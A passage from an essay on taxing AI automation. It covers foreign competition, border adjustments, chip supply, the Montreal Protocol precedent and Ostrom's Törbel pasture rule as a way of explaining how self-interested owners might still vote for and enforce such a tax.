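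A country that taxes automation may lose the work to foreign firms. In the ten-firm example, the tax raises the cost of an AI-performed task from 0.30 to 0.615. A foreign agency that pays only 0.30 could take over most of the translation market, and the local translators would lose their jobs anyway. A restaurant or a hospital faces less foreign competition because its customers are nearby.

Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where people use it, not where the computers are. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre, and countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. But a translation that a foreign agency had already produced with AI would escape the tax because it would arrive as an ordinary import. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest charging imports to match the tax at home, as the European Union does for the carbon emissions of imported steel and cement.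 Officials can estimate a steelworks' emissions from the fuel it burns, but they would find it much harder to count the automated tasks in a foreign office.

AI development can move abroad too, though not quickly. Researchers can change countries within months, but large data centres take longer to build and need advanced chips that very few companies can make. Governments that control the supply of chips therefore have some influence over AI development beyond their borders, but they would still need an agreement with any rival that can make its own chips.

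States have sometimes reached such agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, so manufacturers gained little by moving there. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But refrigerators could use other chemicals, and no army gained an advantage by keeping the old ones. An agreement on AI would have to work without either of these conditions.

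### Rules made by self-interested people

Someone who blames human nature can object that legislators, voters and union members have the same traits as mill owners. On this view, greedy people will write laws that serve their greed, so human nature remains the deeper cause.

Greed can lead an owner to break a voluntary limit but vote for a compulsory one, so the outcome depends on whether there is a rule. In the ten-firm example, every owner earns more under a tax that binds all ten firms and returns the money to them, so she would vote for it without becoming kinder or trusting her rivals. The owners of the Staffordshire potteries made a similar choice when they asked Parliament to limit children's hours, as did the owners of steam-powered mills in Marvel's account.

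Somebody also has to enforce the rule, and self-interest can help with that too. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers shared a summer pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade them to send more cows there than they could feed through the winter. The official who caught an offender kept half the fine, so he had a reason to enforce the rule even if he was not unusually honest. The villagers still had to know one another and be able to count the cows, and automated tasks are harder to count.

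Self-interest doesn't always produce a good rule. The owners in the example would vote for 35% automation because it suits them. If the tax revenue went to workers, each owner would gain 0.006 instead of 0.012 and would vote against the tax, although workers would gain far more than owners lost. Whether the tax passed would then depend on how much power workers had. The screenwriters had enough in 2023 because the studios could not yet make their programmes without them.

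Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to legislate before they stop depending on people's work. But the tax could make governments depend on automation. A government that got much of its revenue from taxing automated tasks would lose money whenever an employer gave a task back to a person.
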